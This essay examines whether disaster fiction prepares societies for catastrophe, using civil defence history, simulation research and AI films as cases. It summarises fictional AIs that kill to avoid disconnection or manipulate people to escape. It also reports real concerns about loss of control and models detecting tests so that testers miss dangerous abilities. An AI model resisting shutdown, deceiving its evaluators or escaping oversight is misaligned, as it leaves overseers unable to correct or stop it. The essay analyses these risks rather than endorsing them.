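# Fiction as Rehearsal for Technological Catastrophe, and What It Means for AI Risk

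## The claim that disaster stories prepare societies

Disaster fiction consists of novels, plays and films about large-scale destruction, such as plague, nuclear war, flood, or machines that turn on their makers. Its defenders often claim that a society that has imagined a disaster will cope better when a real one comes, because its members have already lived through something like it in their heads. The usual word for this is rehearsal. In the strict sense, people rehearse when they practise a response they may later have to give and have a chance to correct it. It is far from obvious that reading a novel meets that description.

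Artificial intelligence (AI) is a good test case because stories about it appeared long before the technology. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued that people were building their own successors and would in time become "the inferior race". *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Musa Giuliano, 2020) discusses Butler's warning alongside Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and the legend of the golem, the clay servant of Jewish folklore. People still appeal to such warnings. World Literature Today's *Science Fiction Tried to Warn Us about AI. Or Did It?* (2023) quotes an email from a film-maker alarmed that "No one seems to remember SkyNet", the military computer of the *Terminator* films. The complaint assumes that those films taught something people could have remembered and used, but the film-maker does not specify what.

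### Burke: stories as equipment

The phrase that scholars still quote for this idea comes from the American critic Kenneth Burke's 1938 essay "Literature as Equipment for Living". Shaplin (2017), in *kenneth burke*, transcribes the core of the argument, which starts from proverbs. Burke thought people coin a proverb when a social situation recurs so often that they need a word for it. They also use the proverb as a strategy for dealing with the situation, whether to console or warn the hearer or to say what to expect. "Look before you leap", for example, names the hasty decision and advises against it. Burke then asked whether the most sophisticated works of art might be "proverbs writ large". Rutten, Soetaert and Vandermeersche (2011), in *Science Fiction and a Rhetorical Analysis of the 'Literature Myth'*, report that his example was *Madame Bovary*, which he thought named a pattern of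 experience common enough in its society to need a name.

Burke's claim is weaker than the word "equipment" suggests. He offered "attitudes" as another name for his strategies, and Rutten and colleagues take him to mean that a story orients its readers towards a situation without prescribing what they should do. He was also writing about typical, recurrent situations, such as unhappy marriages. A machine takeover has never happened, so a story about one has no common experience to condense, and the comparison with proverbs fits it less well.

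Rutten and colleagues answer this problem with an idea from Burke's later work. He borrowed from Aristotle the term entelechy, the tendency of a potential to realise itself, as a seed grows into a particular tree. A satirist who works by entelechy picks out a way of thinking that has begun to take hold, states its rules, and describes what will happen if people follow them completely. Burke admitted that he had read little science fiction, but Rutten and colleagues argue that much of it does this with technology. On their account, a story about the future can equip readers for something new because it builds on a tendency they can already observe. This depends heavily on the writer picking the right tendency.

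Burke acknowledged that people adopt bad strategies. He wrote that a wise strategist does not sit on the side of an active volcano and see a dormant plain, but added, "Often, alas, he will". In *Early Disaster Cinema as Dysfunctional “Equipment for Living”*, Greene and Greene complain that Burke's followers forgot this and assumed that whatever advice a film offers will suit the viewer's life. They imagine a story about castaways who survive by banding together. A viewer who has no group to turn to, and whose problem is hers alone, may find the story gripping and take from it a strategy she cannot use. Greene and Greene make this criticism of three disaster films of the 1970s, *Airport*, *The Poseidon Adventure* and *The Towering Inferno*. They interpret the films but do not observe audiences, so their argument shows that a story could equip people badly, but not how often that happens.

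### Toffler: science fiction as training

The American journalist Alvin Toffler put forward a bolder version. In *Future Shock* (1970), he used the term "future shock" for the stress and disorientation people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. The book had a wide following among forecasters and novelists. The title of John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) pays homage to it, according to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Toffler, Alvin*.

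Toffler began by arguing that people perform better when they know what is coming next. He gave drivers, pilots and cellists as examples, and cited studies of astronauts, displaced families and industrial workers as further evidence. Someone who has thought about an event beforehand has less thinking left to do when it happens. On this point he quoted the line "Thought is action in rehearsal", which he tentatively attributed to Freud.

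He thought "the habit of anticipation" was more valuable than any single piece of advance information, and the faster the world changes, the further ahead that habit has to reach. Similarly, a driver going twenty miles an hour can make an exit even if the sign is right beside it, but a faster driver needs the sign to be further back.

Toffler complained that schools taught the past, added a little about the present and stopped. He described an experiment by the psychologist John Condry, who gave students the opening paragraph of a story about a professor whose adopted daughter is found crying, her clothes torn, and asked them to finish it. Half the students got the paragraph in the past tense and half in the future tense. Those given the past tense wrote full endings with many characters and new dialogue, while those given the future tense wrote sketchy, forced ones. Toffler's remedy was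 to teach courses about the future, with science fiction as required reading. He conceded that critics might be right to despise it as literature, but asked them to treat it as "a kind of sociology of the future". He wanted children to read Arthur C. Clarke, Robert Heinlein and Ray Bradbury for the political, psychological and ethical problems they would face as adults, not for the rocket ships.

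The evidence does not directly support the recommendation. An astronaut in training gets accurate information about a particular flight, while a reader of Bradbury gets invented information about a world that may never exist. Toffler thought the habit mattered more than the content, and he pointed out elsewhere in the book that explorers found the New World with hopelessly inaccurate maps. He may have been right, but he offered no study in which readers of science fiction coped better with change than other people did. Condry's result identifies a weakness in how students imagine the future but does not show that novels correct it. Toffler himself wrote of preparing people for the future that "we know virtually nothing about how to do it".

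He also wrote that students "should not only read", and he turned next to games. One of them, *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum company gave out for its twentieth anniversary, made players choose among technological and social alternatives and showed them how one development led to another. He also wanted twelve-year-olds to write autobiographies of their future selves and look at them again at fifteen. Unlike a novel, the game requires students to make decisions, and the autobiography requires them to make a guess they can later check.

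Teachers have kept the idea going. In *Science Fiction as an Integrative and Holistic Approach to the Future*, Lombardo (2026) describes how he brought science fiction into his courses on the future, and calls the genre the "evolutionary mythology of the future". This description is grander than Toffler's and harder to test.

### The AI stories in question

The same few works come up repeatedly in arguments about AI and fiction. *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, introduced the word "robot". Its robots are artificial workers of flesh, made in a factory. Humans come to live off their labour and stop having children, and then the robots revolt and kill almost everyone. In *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), HAL, the computer that runs a spacecraft, kills all but one of the crew after two astronauts discuss disconnecting it. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United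 States gives a computer control of its nuclear weapons. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart and uses the missiles to make humanity obey. In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war against the human race and later sends a killing machine back through time. Pictures of that machine's metal skeleton still appear beside newspaper articles about AI.

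Two later films are quieter. In *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with his computer's operating system, which has similar romances with hundreds of other people and eventually leaves with the other operating systems. In *Ex Machina* (2014), a young programmer has to judge whether a robot called Ava has a mind. Ava wins his sympathy, uses him to escape, and leaves him locked in the building.

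### What people fear from AI

Researchers and governments worry about several different things, and only some of them resemble these plots.

Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. They judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to tell a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

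A machine can escape its makers' control without resenting them. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, made this point in 1964 using "The Monkey's Paw", an old horror story in which a wish for £200 is granted through a son's death. Musa Giuliano quotes Wiener's worry that learning machines would carry out requests as literally as magic does, giving their owners what they asked for instead of what they meant. This may be the best small example of a story passing on something usable, because it describes a specific fault that an engineer can look for.

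In deliberate misuse, the AI system works as instructed, and the danger comes from the person using it. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use AI in cyber operations. They also report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites a warning from an international meeting of experts in April 2026 that advances in AI were reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse.

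The remaining fear is a slow erosion of human influence, which takes longer to explain because it involves no single event. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well because people steer them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both need human workers and so can't neglect people for long. AI threatens to reduce the need for workers, which would also weaken people's ability to steer. Firms that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete firms that hold back. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy, and ordinary people lose power as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to citizens whose labour it no longer needs. Companies that have grown rich from AI lobby for rules that favour more of it.

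Kulveit and colleagues think people might well notice all this and still fail to stop it, because pressure in one area undoes resistance in another. The economy might appear to be thriving for much of the process.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also discusses the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms to accumulate where others expect one abrupt disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes among its risks a loss of human agency, in which people delegate key decisions to AI until they feel disempowered or can no longer think for themselves.

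The stories cover these fears unevenly. Five of the six are about a machine that escapes its makers' control, usually violently and quickly. None is mainly about a person using an obedient AI to build a weapon. The slow erosion is a minor theme, present in the idle, childless humans of *R.U.R.* and perhaps in the lonely customer of *Her*. If fiction changes how likely people think each scenario is, as Musa Giuliano argues, this imbalance could skew their view of AI risk.

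### Preparedness and familiarity

Almost everyone knows what a burning building looks like, and most people learned it from a screen. But recognising a fire is different from knowing how to escape one. Someone who has watched *The Towering Inferno* five times may recognise the danger at once and still make the mistake of running for the lift. An office worker who has never seen a large fire but walks the escape route twice a year will probably get out.

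The film fan has familiarity, which means recognising a kind of event and having feelings about it without being better able to respond. The office worker has preparedness, which means having the knowledge, skills, resources or arrangements that improve the response when the event comes. For a whole society, the arrangements probably matter most, since sprinklers and a fire brigade protect even people who have never thought about fire.

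Familiarity can lead to preparedness, and a fair version of the claim about fiction has to allow for that. A frightening film might move voters to demand a stricter fire code. The code would be the preparedness, and anyone who credited the film would have to show that it helped bring the code about. Burke's "attitudes" are closer to familiarity than to preparedness, though a sound attitude could help a person act. Toffler was plainly claiming preparedness.

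For AI, the arrangements Bengio and colleagues describe include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions able to respond to new threats. Knowing the story of Skynet doesn't provide any of these. The essayist in World Literature Today doubts that the people building AI ever forgot the old warnings, and suspects that they embraced the exciting parts of the stories and dismissed the rest. If so, the film-maker's complaint about forgetting is wrong, and the question is whether a century of AI fiction has prepared societies for the dangers or only made the dangers familiar.

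## What would make a story a rehearsal

Actors rehearse a play by saying the lines they will later say in public, while a director stops them and makes them try again. In a fire drill, office workers leave their desks and walk down the stairs they would use in a fire. The actors know what will happen on the night, and the office workers may never see a fire, but the two activities have five things in common. The people who practise are the ones who would have to do the real thing. They have a part, meaning something definite to do. The practice is similar enough to the real event that the same actions work in both. They practise more than once, and someone or something corrects them.

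Correction is the easiest of these to overlook. Without it, a person who practises badly gets better at doing the wrong thing. A columnist in Hawke's Bay Today describes a New Zealand earthquake drill in which the youngest pupils had kept standing up during practice until older ones corrected them. The columnist was at home when the sirens sounded and kept drinking coffee while thinking about the missing emergency kit and the unsecured furniture. The columnist was imagining the disaster, perhaps more vividly than the children were, but had nothing to practise, so only the children were rehearsing.

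Emergency planners define exercises in much the same way. The British Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024) defines an exercise as "a process to train for, assess, practice and improve performance". According to *Crisis Exercises*, a paper on whether such events waste time and money, one of their main functions is to turn the lessons of earlier exercises into habits and to find new lessons. Exercises also help correct the plan, through written reports of a kind that readers of novels don't produce. A sample report in the Cabinet Office's *Exercising Good Practice Annexes* records that participants did not understand who was in charge of the crisis, and recommends a simpler structure with clear written instructions.

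A rehearsal needs to resemble the real event in the things people's response depends on. A fire drill works without a fire because it uses the real stairs, alarm and crowd of colleagues. A disaster film usually shows convincing flames, but not the stairs the viewer would have to use in a real fire.

Rehearsal also differs from forecasts, warnings and simulations, which people often confuse with it. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is. It can be right even if nobody practises anything, so showing that a novelist foresaw something doesn't show that readers rehearsed for it. A warning gives people a reason to act, and it may succeed by preventing the event. One work can be both a forecast and a warning, as Samuel Butler's prediction of mechanical successors was. A simulation is a working model of an event, and it can run on a computer with no human taking part.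 A flight simulator provides a rehearsal only when a pilot practises in it.

### Rehearsing nuclear war

Cold War civil defence was the largest attempt to make whole populations rehearse a technological catastrophe. CNA (2026), an American research organisation, quotes a definition of civil defence as protective measures and emergency relief that civilians carry out in case of attack, sabotage or natural disaster. In *Stages of Emergency*, the performance historian Tracy C. Davis (2007) studied civil defence exercises held in the United States, Canada and Britain during the 1950s and 1960s, and treated them fairly literally as theatre. Boy Scouts played casualties, housewives arranged the protection of their homes, and clergy trained to manage shelters. In "occupancy tests", people stayed shut in for up to two weeks so that organisers could see how confinement affected them. Civil servants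 held their own exercises in secret.

Not everyone who took part in these events was rehearsing. The Casualties Union, a British group, specialised in acting out injuries. Hektoen International (2019) describes how its members took up atomic war scenarios in the 1950s, when the Home Office required the emergency services to train for them, and mentions a large joint exercise across the Oxford and Reading regions. A first-aider who had to decide which casualty to treat was practising her own future job, while the volunteer playing the casualty was helping her practise.

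Operation Alert, an American drill that began in 1954, divided the parts even more unequally, giving officials a much fuller rehearsal than the public. According to PBS's *Operation Alert*, citizens in the "target" areas had to take cover for fifteen minutes, while officials tested their communications and practised leaving the capital, and President Eisenhower moved to a tent city outside Washington. In *Charade of Civil Defense*, Meisler thought most Americans were still going along with the seventh drill, in 1960, and performing "the few steps assigned them", though twenty students in Schenectady refused to shelter.

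In *Unintended Protection Factor*, Heibel separates active civil defence programmes, chiefly practice scenarios for officials and civil defence members along with some school drills, from passive ones such as travelling exhibits, handouts and newspaper advertisements. He finds that the government relied mainly on passive programmes. Much of civil defence was therefore not rehearsal, and disaster fiction is closer to the exhibits than to the drills.

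Civil defence tests in the Nevada desert showed the difference between practising for a disaster and watching one. In March 1953 and May 1955 the Federal Civil Defense Administration built two small towns there, furnished the houses, put mannequin families in them and broadcast the atomic explosions that hit them on television. The agency called the project Survival Town, but people came to know it as Doom Town. *Doom Town, Nevada Test Site, and the Popular Imagination of Atomic Disaster* (2023) argues that the broadcasts, which officials hoped would teach people how to survive, spread anxiety instead. Its evidence is press coverage, letters and official records, which are a good guide to how people talked about the tests but a rough one to what the whole country felt. The article also describes civil defence workers who sat in trenches near the blast, and others who practised crouching against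 the shock. Robert Norman, a Las Vegas resident, would have nothing to do during the 1953 explosion except watch it on television, which he planned to do from his front room with a cup of hot coffee.

Even the people who did practise may have practised for an attack unlike the one they would have faced. *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* argues that planners needed the public to believe in self-protection, and so presented an "ideal" nuclear attack that Americans could cope with. Drills can also go out of date as weapons change. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that the early evacuation plans assumed several hours between the radar warning and the arrival of Soviet bombers, and that "duck and cover" also dated from the age of the manned bomber. The Soviet Union first tested thermonuclear weapons in 1953. Since no nuclear attack came, the history of civil defence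 can't show that rehearsing would have saved people.

A more basic objection is that exercises only teach people a script. *The myth of preparedness* makes this objection to Project Argus, a series of British counterterrorism exercises in which participants watch a bombing on a DVD and decide what to do. Their decisions follow a set timetable in which they communicate with those nearby in the first five minutes, take control by fifteen and reassure people by forty. The paper argues that the organisers claim to prepare people for the unexpected but have settled in advance what will happen and what counts as a good response. *Practicing Uncertainty*, a study of Israeli exercises, describes a different result. The organisers also chose the scenario beforehand, but acting it out produced separate incidents with unplanned consequences, which exposed new problems.

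Both accounts may well be right about the exercises they describe. One example in *The myth of preparedness* also supports the other account. In an aircraft evacuation exercise, passengers stayed in their seats waiting for a lead from two cabin staff, not realising that the staff were playing dead. The article treats this as a sign that exercises make people passive, but it is also the sort of fault a drill should reveal, because real cabin staff might die in a crash. Participants can expose such faults by doing something the organisers did not expect. A reader can't test a novel this way, because the plot stays the same whatever she would have done.

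### Imagining a future and performing one

In *Preemption, precaution, preparedness* (2010), the geographer Ben Anderson provides terms for this difference. He asks how governments act on events that may never happen, and finds three ways they make such events seem present enough to act on.

Calculation turns the future into numbers. Anderson's example is a model for insurers that generates about 2,000 possible pandemics, varying factors such as the deadliness of the virus and the place of the outbreak, and estimates the losses across the set. Imagination produces pictures and stories instead. A British government programme on infrastructure and climate change wrote four scenarios. In one, "tribal trading", cities are empty and there are clusters of rural communities after a run of extreme weather. Each scenario came with an artist's impression, an invented history from 2005 to 2055 and short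 stories about people living in that world. The report warned readers not to use any one scenario as a prediction.

In performance, people act as if the future had arrived. Dark Winter, an American exercise held in June 2001, simulated a terrorist release of smallpox in three shopping malls. Twelve former senior officials played the National Security Council, and five journalists took part in a mock press conference. According to Anderson, performance adds bodily experience, including stress, excitement and sometimes boredom.

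Disaster fiction is a form of imagination, and Anderson includes science fiction readers in a list of people who relate to the future by imagining it. He does not draw a very sharp line between imagination and performance, since performance also needs imagination. The Dark Winter exercise, for example, needed a written scenario, but rehearsal in the strict sense also requires performance.

Dark Winter was an odd rehearsal, though, because its leading players were *former* officials, who would not necessarily have been in charge of a real outbreak. Anderson, drawing on work by Andrew Lakoff, reports that the exercise mattered because it created a sense of urgency and because players later described to congressional hearings their horror at the lack of preparation. If a role-playing exercise can do most of its good as a warning, by alarming people, a film could do some of the same good without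 anyone having rehearsed.

Anderson also separates three justifications for acting early. Under precaution, a government has identified a threat and tries to stop it before the damage becomes irreversible, as with limits on carbon emissions. Preemption means acting before the threat has properly taken shape. His main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and he stresses that preemptive action can produce new threats. Preparedness means accepting that the event may happen and trying to limit its effects. British cities, for instance, have set up backup communications for businesses and rest centres for people who have to leave their homes.

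Rehearsal serves preparedness, because it gets people ready for something they expect to face. If a film frightened a government into banning a dangerous machine, that would be precaution. The ban might be far better than a well-drilled response to an attack by the machine, but it would be odd to say that the film had rehearsed anyone. Anderson's scheme sorts cases and does not measure how well any of them work. He does caution that making a future vivid does not guarantee that anyone will act on it, which applies to fiction in particular, and he notes that critics of apocalyptic climate imagery worry that it produces apathy.

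### What a story could leave behind

To prepare people, a story must have an effect that lasts after they finish reading. It could improve their knowledge, skill, composure or institutional arrangements, and evidence for one of these effects is not evidence for the others.

Knowledge is the easiest thing to get from a story. A reader can learn from a novel that a virus spreads before its victims feel ill, if the novelist has it right. The Nevada tests produced this kind of knowledge for planners, and within weeks of the second one officials were telling motorists that modern cars gave some protection in an atomic blast. Skill is harder to get from a story because people mostly acquire it through practice. Someone who has read ten novels about surgeons has probably learned some anatomy, but not how to operate.

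Fiction may not teach composure, or keeping one's head, even though this is where it might seem to have its best chance, since stories and exercises both work on feelings. Anderson and Adey observed British emergency exercises and interviewed planners for *Affect and Security*, and concluded that the exercises work partly by making people feel they are inside an emergency, but that feeling doesn't necessarily steady anyone. In the 1950s the US Army held exercises for soldiers at live nuclear tests. Its researchers, quoted in The National Interest's *No Longer Classified*, found that emotional reactions to atomic dangers "were not changed appreciably" and questioned whether the exercises were worth the money. The soldiers may have had little fear to lose, since they reacted more strongly to questions about ordinary combat than to questions about the bomb, and questionnaire answers are a poor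 guide to behaviour under attack. Still, if standing a few thousand yards from a nuclear explosion changed soldiers' feelings so little, it would be rash to assume that watching a film changes people's feelings a lot.

Emergency arrangements can outlast the public's interest in them. In Minnesota, according to MNopedia, public interest in civil defence rose during the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1961 and 1962, then quickly fell. The state's Civil Defense Department carried on, shifted towards natural disasters in the mid-1960s and later became the Emergency Services Division. *Three Minutes to Midnight*, a thesis on the Nixon, Carter and Reagan years, describes a similar federal policy of "dual use", under which officials told the public to plan for nuclear attack and natural disasters together. Radios and telephone lists kept for a nuclear attack can also be useful in a flood.

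People may also be more willing to support public preparations for a disaster than to make their own. The Awl's *Atomic Moms* cites a 1960 Gallup poll in which 71 percent backed the idea of a law requiring communities to build public shelters, while only 11 percent had done anything themselves to get ready for a nuclear attack. Support in a poll doesn't mean that a law will pass, but the gap suggests that anyone looking for the effects of disaster fiction should examine legislation as well as household preparations.

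Institutions also find it hard to make imagination routine. *Performing preemption* (2014) describes how agencies in several fields tried to do so after the 9/11 Commission faulted American security services for too little imagination, and how they ran into numerous obstacles and reversals.

### The argument in four premises

With these distinctions in place, the case for fiction as rehearsal looks like this:

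1. Stories let audiences model the event, that is, work out in their minds how it might unfold.
2. The modelling leaves a lasting change that people can use.
3. The real event is similar enough to the story for the change to apply.
4. The people who have changed are the people who must act, or they can make institutions act.

Therefore society is better prepared.

To test premise 1, researchers could check whether people who had seen a film reasoned better about a case that was not in it than people who had watched something else. Viewers' reports that the film was gripping would provide little support. The research on mental simulation in the next section is relevant to this premise. To test premise 2, researchers would need to give viewers a decision to make or a task to carry out months later, because remembering a detail such as the name Skynet would not be sufficient evidence.

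Testing premise 3 means comparing the story with real events, mainly on the features that the response depends on. If the machine in the story hates people and the real one has misunderstood an instruction, the difference may not matter to someone whose only job is to cut the power, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to find the fault. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the comparison has to rely on smaller incidents, laboratory tests and theory, so premise 3 will stay uncertain longer than the others.

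Premise 4 is a question for historians, who would need to find out who saw the film, what those people did next, and whether they were already planning to do it. A politician's later remark that the film changed everything is weak evidence. A memo written the week after the politician saw it is better, particularly if earlier drafts of the policy survive and show what changed.

The premises also have to be true of the same case. Nobody is better prepared if students with no power learn something from a novel, a film gets one detail right, and a president who loves the cinema learns something false, even though these cases together might seem to support all four premises. Premise 2 also has a gap, because a change can be lasting and usable and still be bad. Someone who learns from films that a rogue computer always announces itself may be slower to notice one that doesn't. The conclusion follows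 only if the useful lessons outweigh the misleading ones.

The second half of premise 4 includes persuasion, which is not rehearsal. A frightened audience that presses its government to hire inspectors has not practised inspecting anything. Persuasion may be the more promising way for fiction to do good, but a defender who relies on it has changed the claim and needs evidence about politics rather than about learning.

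### A viewer, a legislator and an engineer

A man watching *Ex Machina* is a borderline case of rehearsal. Like the programmer in the film, he has to decide whether to trust the robot Ava, and if he does, the ending shows him his mistake. But this correction comes from the screenwriter, and another writer could have made Ava sincere and proved the suspicious viewer wrong. What he learns is therefore only as good as the writer's guess about how such machines behave. He also makes the judgement just once, and unless his work involves assessing AI systems, he may never have to make it again. The film has certainly made the situation more familiar to him and may have made him usefully suspicious.

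A legislator sees *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, is appalled, and votes for a law requiring humans to make decisions about launching missiles. If the film changed her vote, it persuaded her, but it gave her no practice in drafting the law or running a crisis. The law is an institutional precaution. If she had also voted to fund trained crews who could take over from a failing computer, that would have been preparedness. To rehearse her own part in an emergency, she would need something like a tabletop exercise, in which she had to make decisions and deal with their consequences.

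The engineer has the best claim to have rehearsed. She watches *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL lip-reads two astronauts discussing whether to disconnect it and later kills one of them. The scene reminds her that the system she looks after can read the messages her team would use to arrange a shutdown. She rewrites the procedure so that the team arranges shutdowns where the system has no access and cuts the power with a separate switch. All four premises hold, at least if the new procedure works: she modelled the event, she wrote down what she had learned, the film resembled her situation in the one respect that mattered, and she was the person responsible. Before crediting the film, one would still have to check that she had not already planned the change or taken it from a safety manual.

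But she hasn't rehearsed anything either. Her colleagues rehearse when they try out the new procedure, discover that the switch is behind a locked door and the man with the key is on holiday, fix the problem, and try again.

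## Fiction as mental simulation

The first premise of the argument was that stories let audiences model an event. Psychologists who defend a similar idea call the process mental simulation, meaning that people imagine a situation as if they were in it. Oatley (2008), in *The mind's flight simulator*, proposed that fiction is "a kind of simulation that runs on minds". In Scientific American, he recalled that Raymond Mar, then a graduate student, took up the idea and reasoned that people might gain social experience from novels, just as pilots gain practice in flight simulators.

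If fiction works like a flight simulator, reading stories should make people better at something outside the stories, and researchers can test that prediction. The comparison is imperfect, because a novel can't give readers feedback on their mistakes as a simulator does for pilots.

### From the page to the memory

Mar and Oatley's *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience* (2008) sets out the theory in full, using "simulation" in two senses. A story is a simplified model of how people deal with one another, much as a weather program is a simplified model of the atmosphere. Reading it also produces an experience somewhat like being there. We can follow this process step by step in a famous scene from *2001*, though Mar and Oatley don't lay it out as a sequence themselves. The astronaut Dave Bowman is outside the ship in a small pod, and HAL refuses to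 let him back in.

The viewer first builds a model of the situation, keeping track of where Bowman is, which doors HAL controls and what each knows about the other's plans. Readers of a novel do this from words alone. Mar and Oatley cite research suggesting that the word "egg" calls up a different shape when the egg is in a frying pan than when it is in its shell. They also borrow the critic Elaine Scarry's observation that a writer can make a wall seem solid by mentioning a shadow that passes over it. Readers fill in the rest from what they know about walls.

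Next the viewer takes on Bowman's goal of getting inside the ship and starts looking for a way in. She doesn't have to imagine that she is Bowman, and it may be better not to. Mar and Oatley describe an unpublished experiment with several versions of an erotic scene, some filmed as if through one partner's eyes and others from outside. Judging by viewers' heart rates, the view through the partner's eyes did not work well. People seem to get most involved when they follow the plans of a character they like from an observer's position. This complicates the idea of fiction as rehearsal, since an observer is following someone else's decisions.

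The viewer's emotions depend on how those plans are going. She feels dread when HAL refuses and relief when Bowman gets in through the emergency airlock. Mar and Oatley think such fear feels genuine even though the viewer knows nothing threatens her. Following Indian literary theorists, they add that the emotions people feel in response to art are related to everyday ones but not identical to them. The difference may be useful, because it lets people explore what a war would be like without being injured or traumatized.

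Finally, people have to remember some of this in a form that applies to other situations. Mar and Oatley compare a story to the equation for a swinging pendulum, which leaves out the colour of the bob, so it can also describe a car's suspension. A story leaves out most of daily life, and what remains may fit many cases. A viewer of *2001* might come away thinking that nobody should let a computer control all the doors. The article's best evidence for a lasting effect is a 1978 study by Katz and Zalk of highly prejudiced schoolchildren. After one fifteen-minute story with African-American characters, the children showed less prejudice than others whose story had white characters, and the effect was still there four months later.

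That was a change of attitude, though, and Mar and Oatley claim more than that. They argue that reading about a painful break-up gives people knowledge they can use when they go through their own, but they cite no study of readers going through break-ups. Many experiments on how people understand text support the early steps of their theory, but the last step, that remembering a story helps people act better, is supported mostly by its plausibility.

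### Dreams and horror films as practice for danger

Mar and Oatley write mainly about love, rivalry and other dealings between people. A theory about danger has to come from research on dreams. Revonsuo (2000), in *The reinterpretation of dreams*, proposed the threat simulation hypothesis, which is that dreaming evolved to simulate threatening events. Early humans led short and dangerous lives, so anyone whose dreams gave them practice in noticing and avoiding threats would have been more likely to survive and have children. *Dreaming during the COVID-19 pandemic* divides the supposed practice into learning to recognise threats faster and rehearsing the right response to them.

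Revonsuo and Valli (2000), in *Dreaming and consciousness*, tested the hypothesis on 592 dreams from 52 people. As they had predicted, threats were more frequent and more severe in the dreams than in waking life, and the dreamers tended to defend themselves in relevant ways. Zadra and Donderi (2001), in *Threat perceptions and avoidance in recurrent dreams*, replied that many types of recurrent dream contain no threat, and that the threats in the rest are not always realistic. The article on pandemic dreams also cites studies in which dreamers failed to escape in most of their dreams, which casts doubt on the idea that such dreams are practice in escaping.

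Counting the threats in dreams can't show that dreamers cope better afterwards. Brandão, Scott and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Dream content and slow waves benefit prey against predator*. Pairs of volunteers played a shooting game for 45 minutes, one as a predator with a gun and the other as unarmed prey. They then had up to 130 minutes to nap, described any dreams, and played again in the same roles. Among the ten prey players whose dreams the researchers could rate, those who dreamed more about the game improved their scores more (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect). Among the six predators who dreamed, there was no significant link.

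Ten people is a very small sample, and the prey as a group did not score significantly better after the nap. The players who dreamed about the game may have been the ones who cared most about winning, which could have improved their play without any help from the dream. A simulation also doesn't need a purpose. *Constructive episodic simulation in dreams* contrasts Revonsuo's view with that of the dream researcher Domhoff, who also thinks dreams simulate waking life but doesn't claim that they prepare people for it.

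Clasen, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and Johnson (2018) extended the hypothesis to horror in *Horror, Personality, and Threat Simulation*. They argue that people evolved to enjoy simulated threats because feeling strong fear in a safe place prepares them for real danger. They surveyed 1,070 people in the United States, recruited online. Of these, 54.5 percent agreed that they tended to enjoy horror, and about 79 percent preferred it to be at least moderately frightening. They count this in favour of their theory, since a simulation that frightened nobody would be poor practice. The results are also evidence against the old idea that horror purges people of fear. In the survey, 52 percent said they were more scared in the hours after watching or reading horror than they would have been after another kind of entertainment, and fewer than 6 percent said they were less scared.

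People who believed in the paranormal preferred horror about the supernatural. Clasen and colleagues take this to mean that audiences seek out threats they find plausible, as one would expect if they were preparing for them. If so, some are preparing for threats that don't exist. The survey recorded what people liked and how they felt, but didn't test whether they could cope with danger. Clasen and colleagues later took up that question in a study of horror fans during the Covid-19 pandemic.

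Miller, White and Scrivner (2024), in *Surfing uncertainty with screams*, explain the appeal of horror differently. On their theory, the brain constantly predicts what it will sense next, and people feel good when they reduce their uncertainty faster than they expected to. A horror film provides uncertainty in doses they can manage. This is also a theory about learning, but part of it counts against the idea that horror teaches people about the dangers they are likely to meet. A chainsaw is a heavy and inefficient weapon, and Miller and colleagues think film-makers favour it because its teeth and roar resemble those of a predator. They point out that if the number of deaths were what mattered, every villain would have an automatic rifle. So even if viewers do get some practice, it may be practice for facing predators. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear doesn't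 resemble a predator, and would be hard to put in a horror film.

### Pinker's catalogue and Fodor's ring

In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that fiction is useful because it supplies "a mental catalogue of the fatal conundrums we might face someday", along with the results of strategies people might try. His example was *Hamlet*, in which a man must decide what to do about an uncle who has married his mother and who he suspects murdered his father.

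Fodor (1998), in *The Trouble with Psychological Darwinism*, a review for the London Review of Books, mockingly agreed that this was a good question and added another from Wagner's *Das Rheingold*. What should he do if he had paid the giants who built his new castle with a ring he got by kidnapping a dwarf, and then found that he needed that ring to stay immortal and rule the world? Fodor wrote that it would be wise to think about this in advance because "you can never have too much insurance".

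Biblio-excerptise's *How the Mind Works*, a page of notes on Pinker's book, quotes at length the serious argument behind the joke. Fodor objected to the habit of explaining what people do by finding a purpose it would serve. A man carrying an umbrella may want to keep dry, or he may be returning it to its owner. Both motives fit what he is doing, so we can't tell from the umbrella alone which one he has. Similarly, the fact that it would be sensible to read novels as insurance is no evidence that people read them for that reason rather than just because they like them.

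Fodor's argument counts against Pinker's account of *why* people enjoy fiction, and equally against the survey of horror fans. We would expect some people to like frightening films if horror were practice for danger, but also if they just enjoyed thrills, and Clasen and colleagues found that thrill-seekers liked horror more. But Fodor's argument doesn't address whether stories teach people anything. Children play football because it is fun, and get fitter anyway. Only the effect matters for the rehearsal argument, so a defender can give up Pinker's explanation of the pleasure without weakening the argument much.

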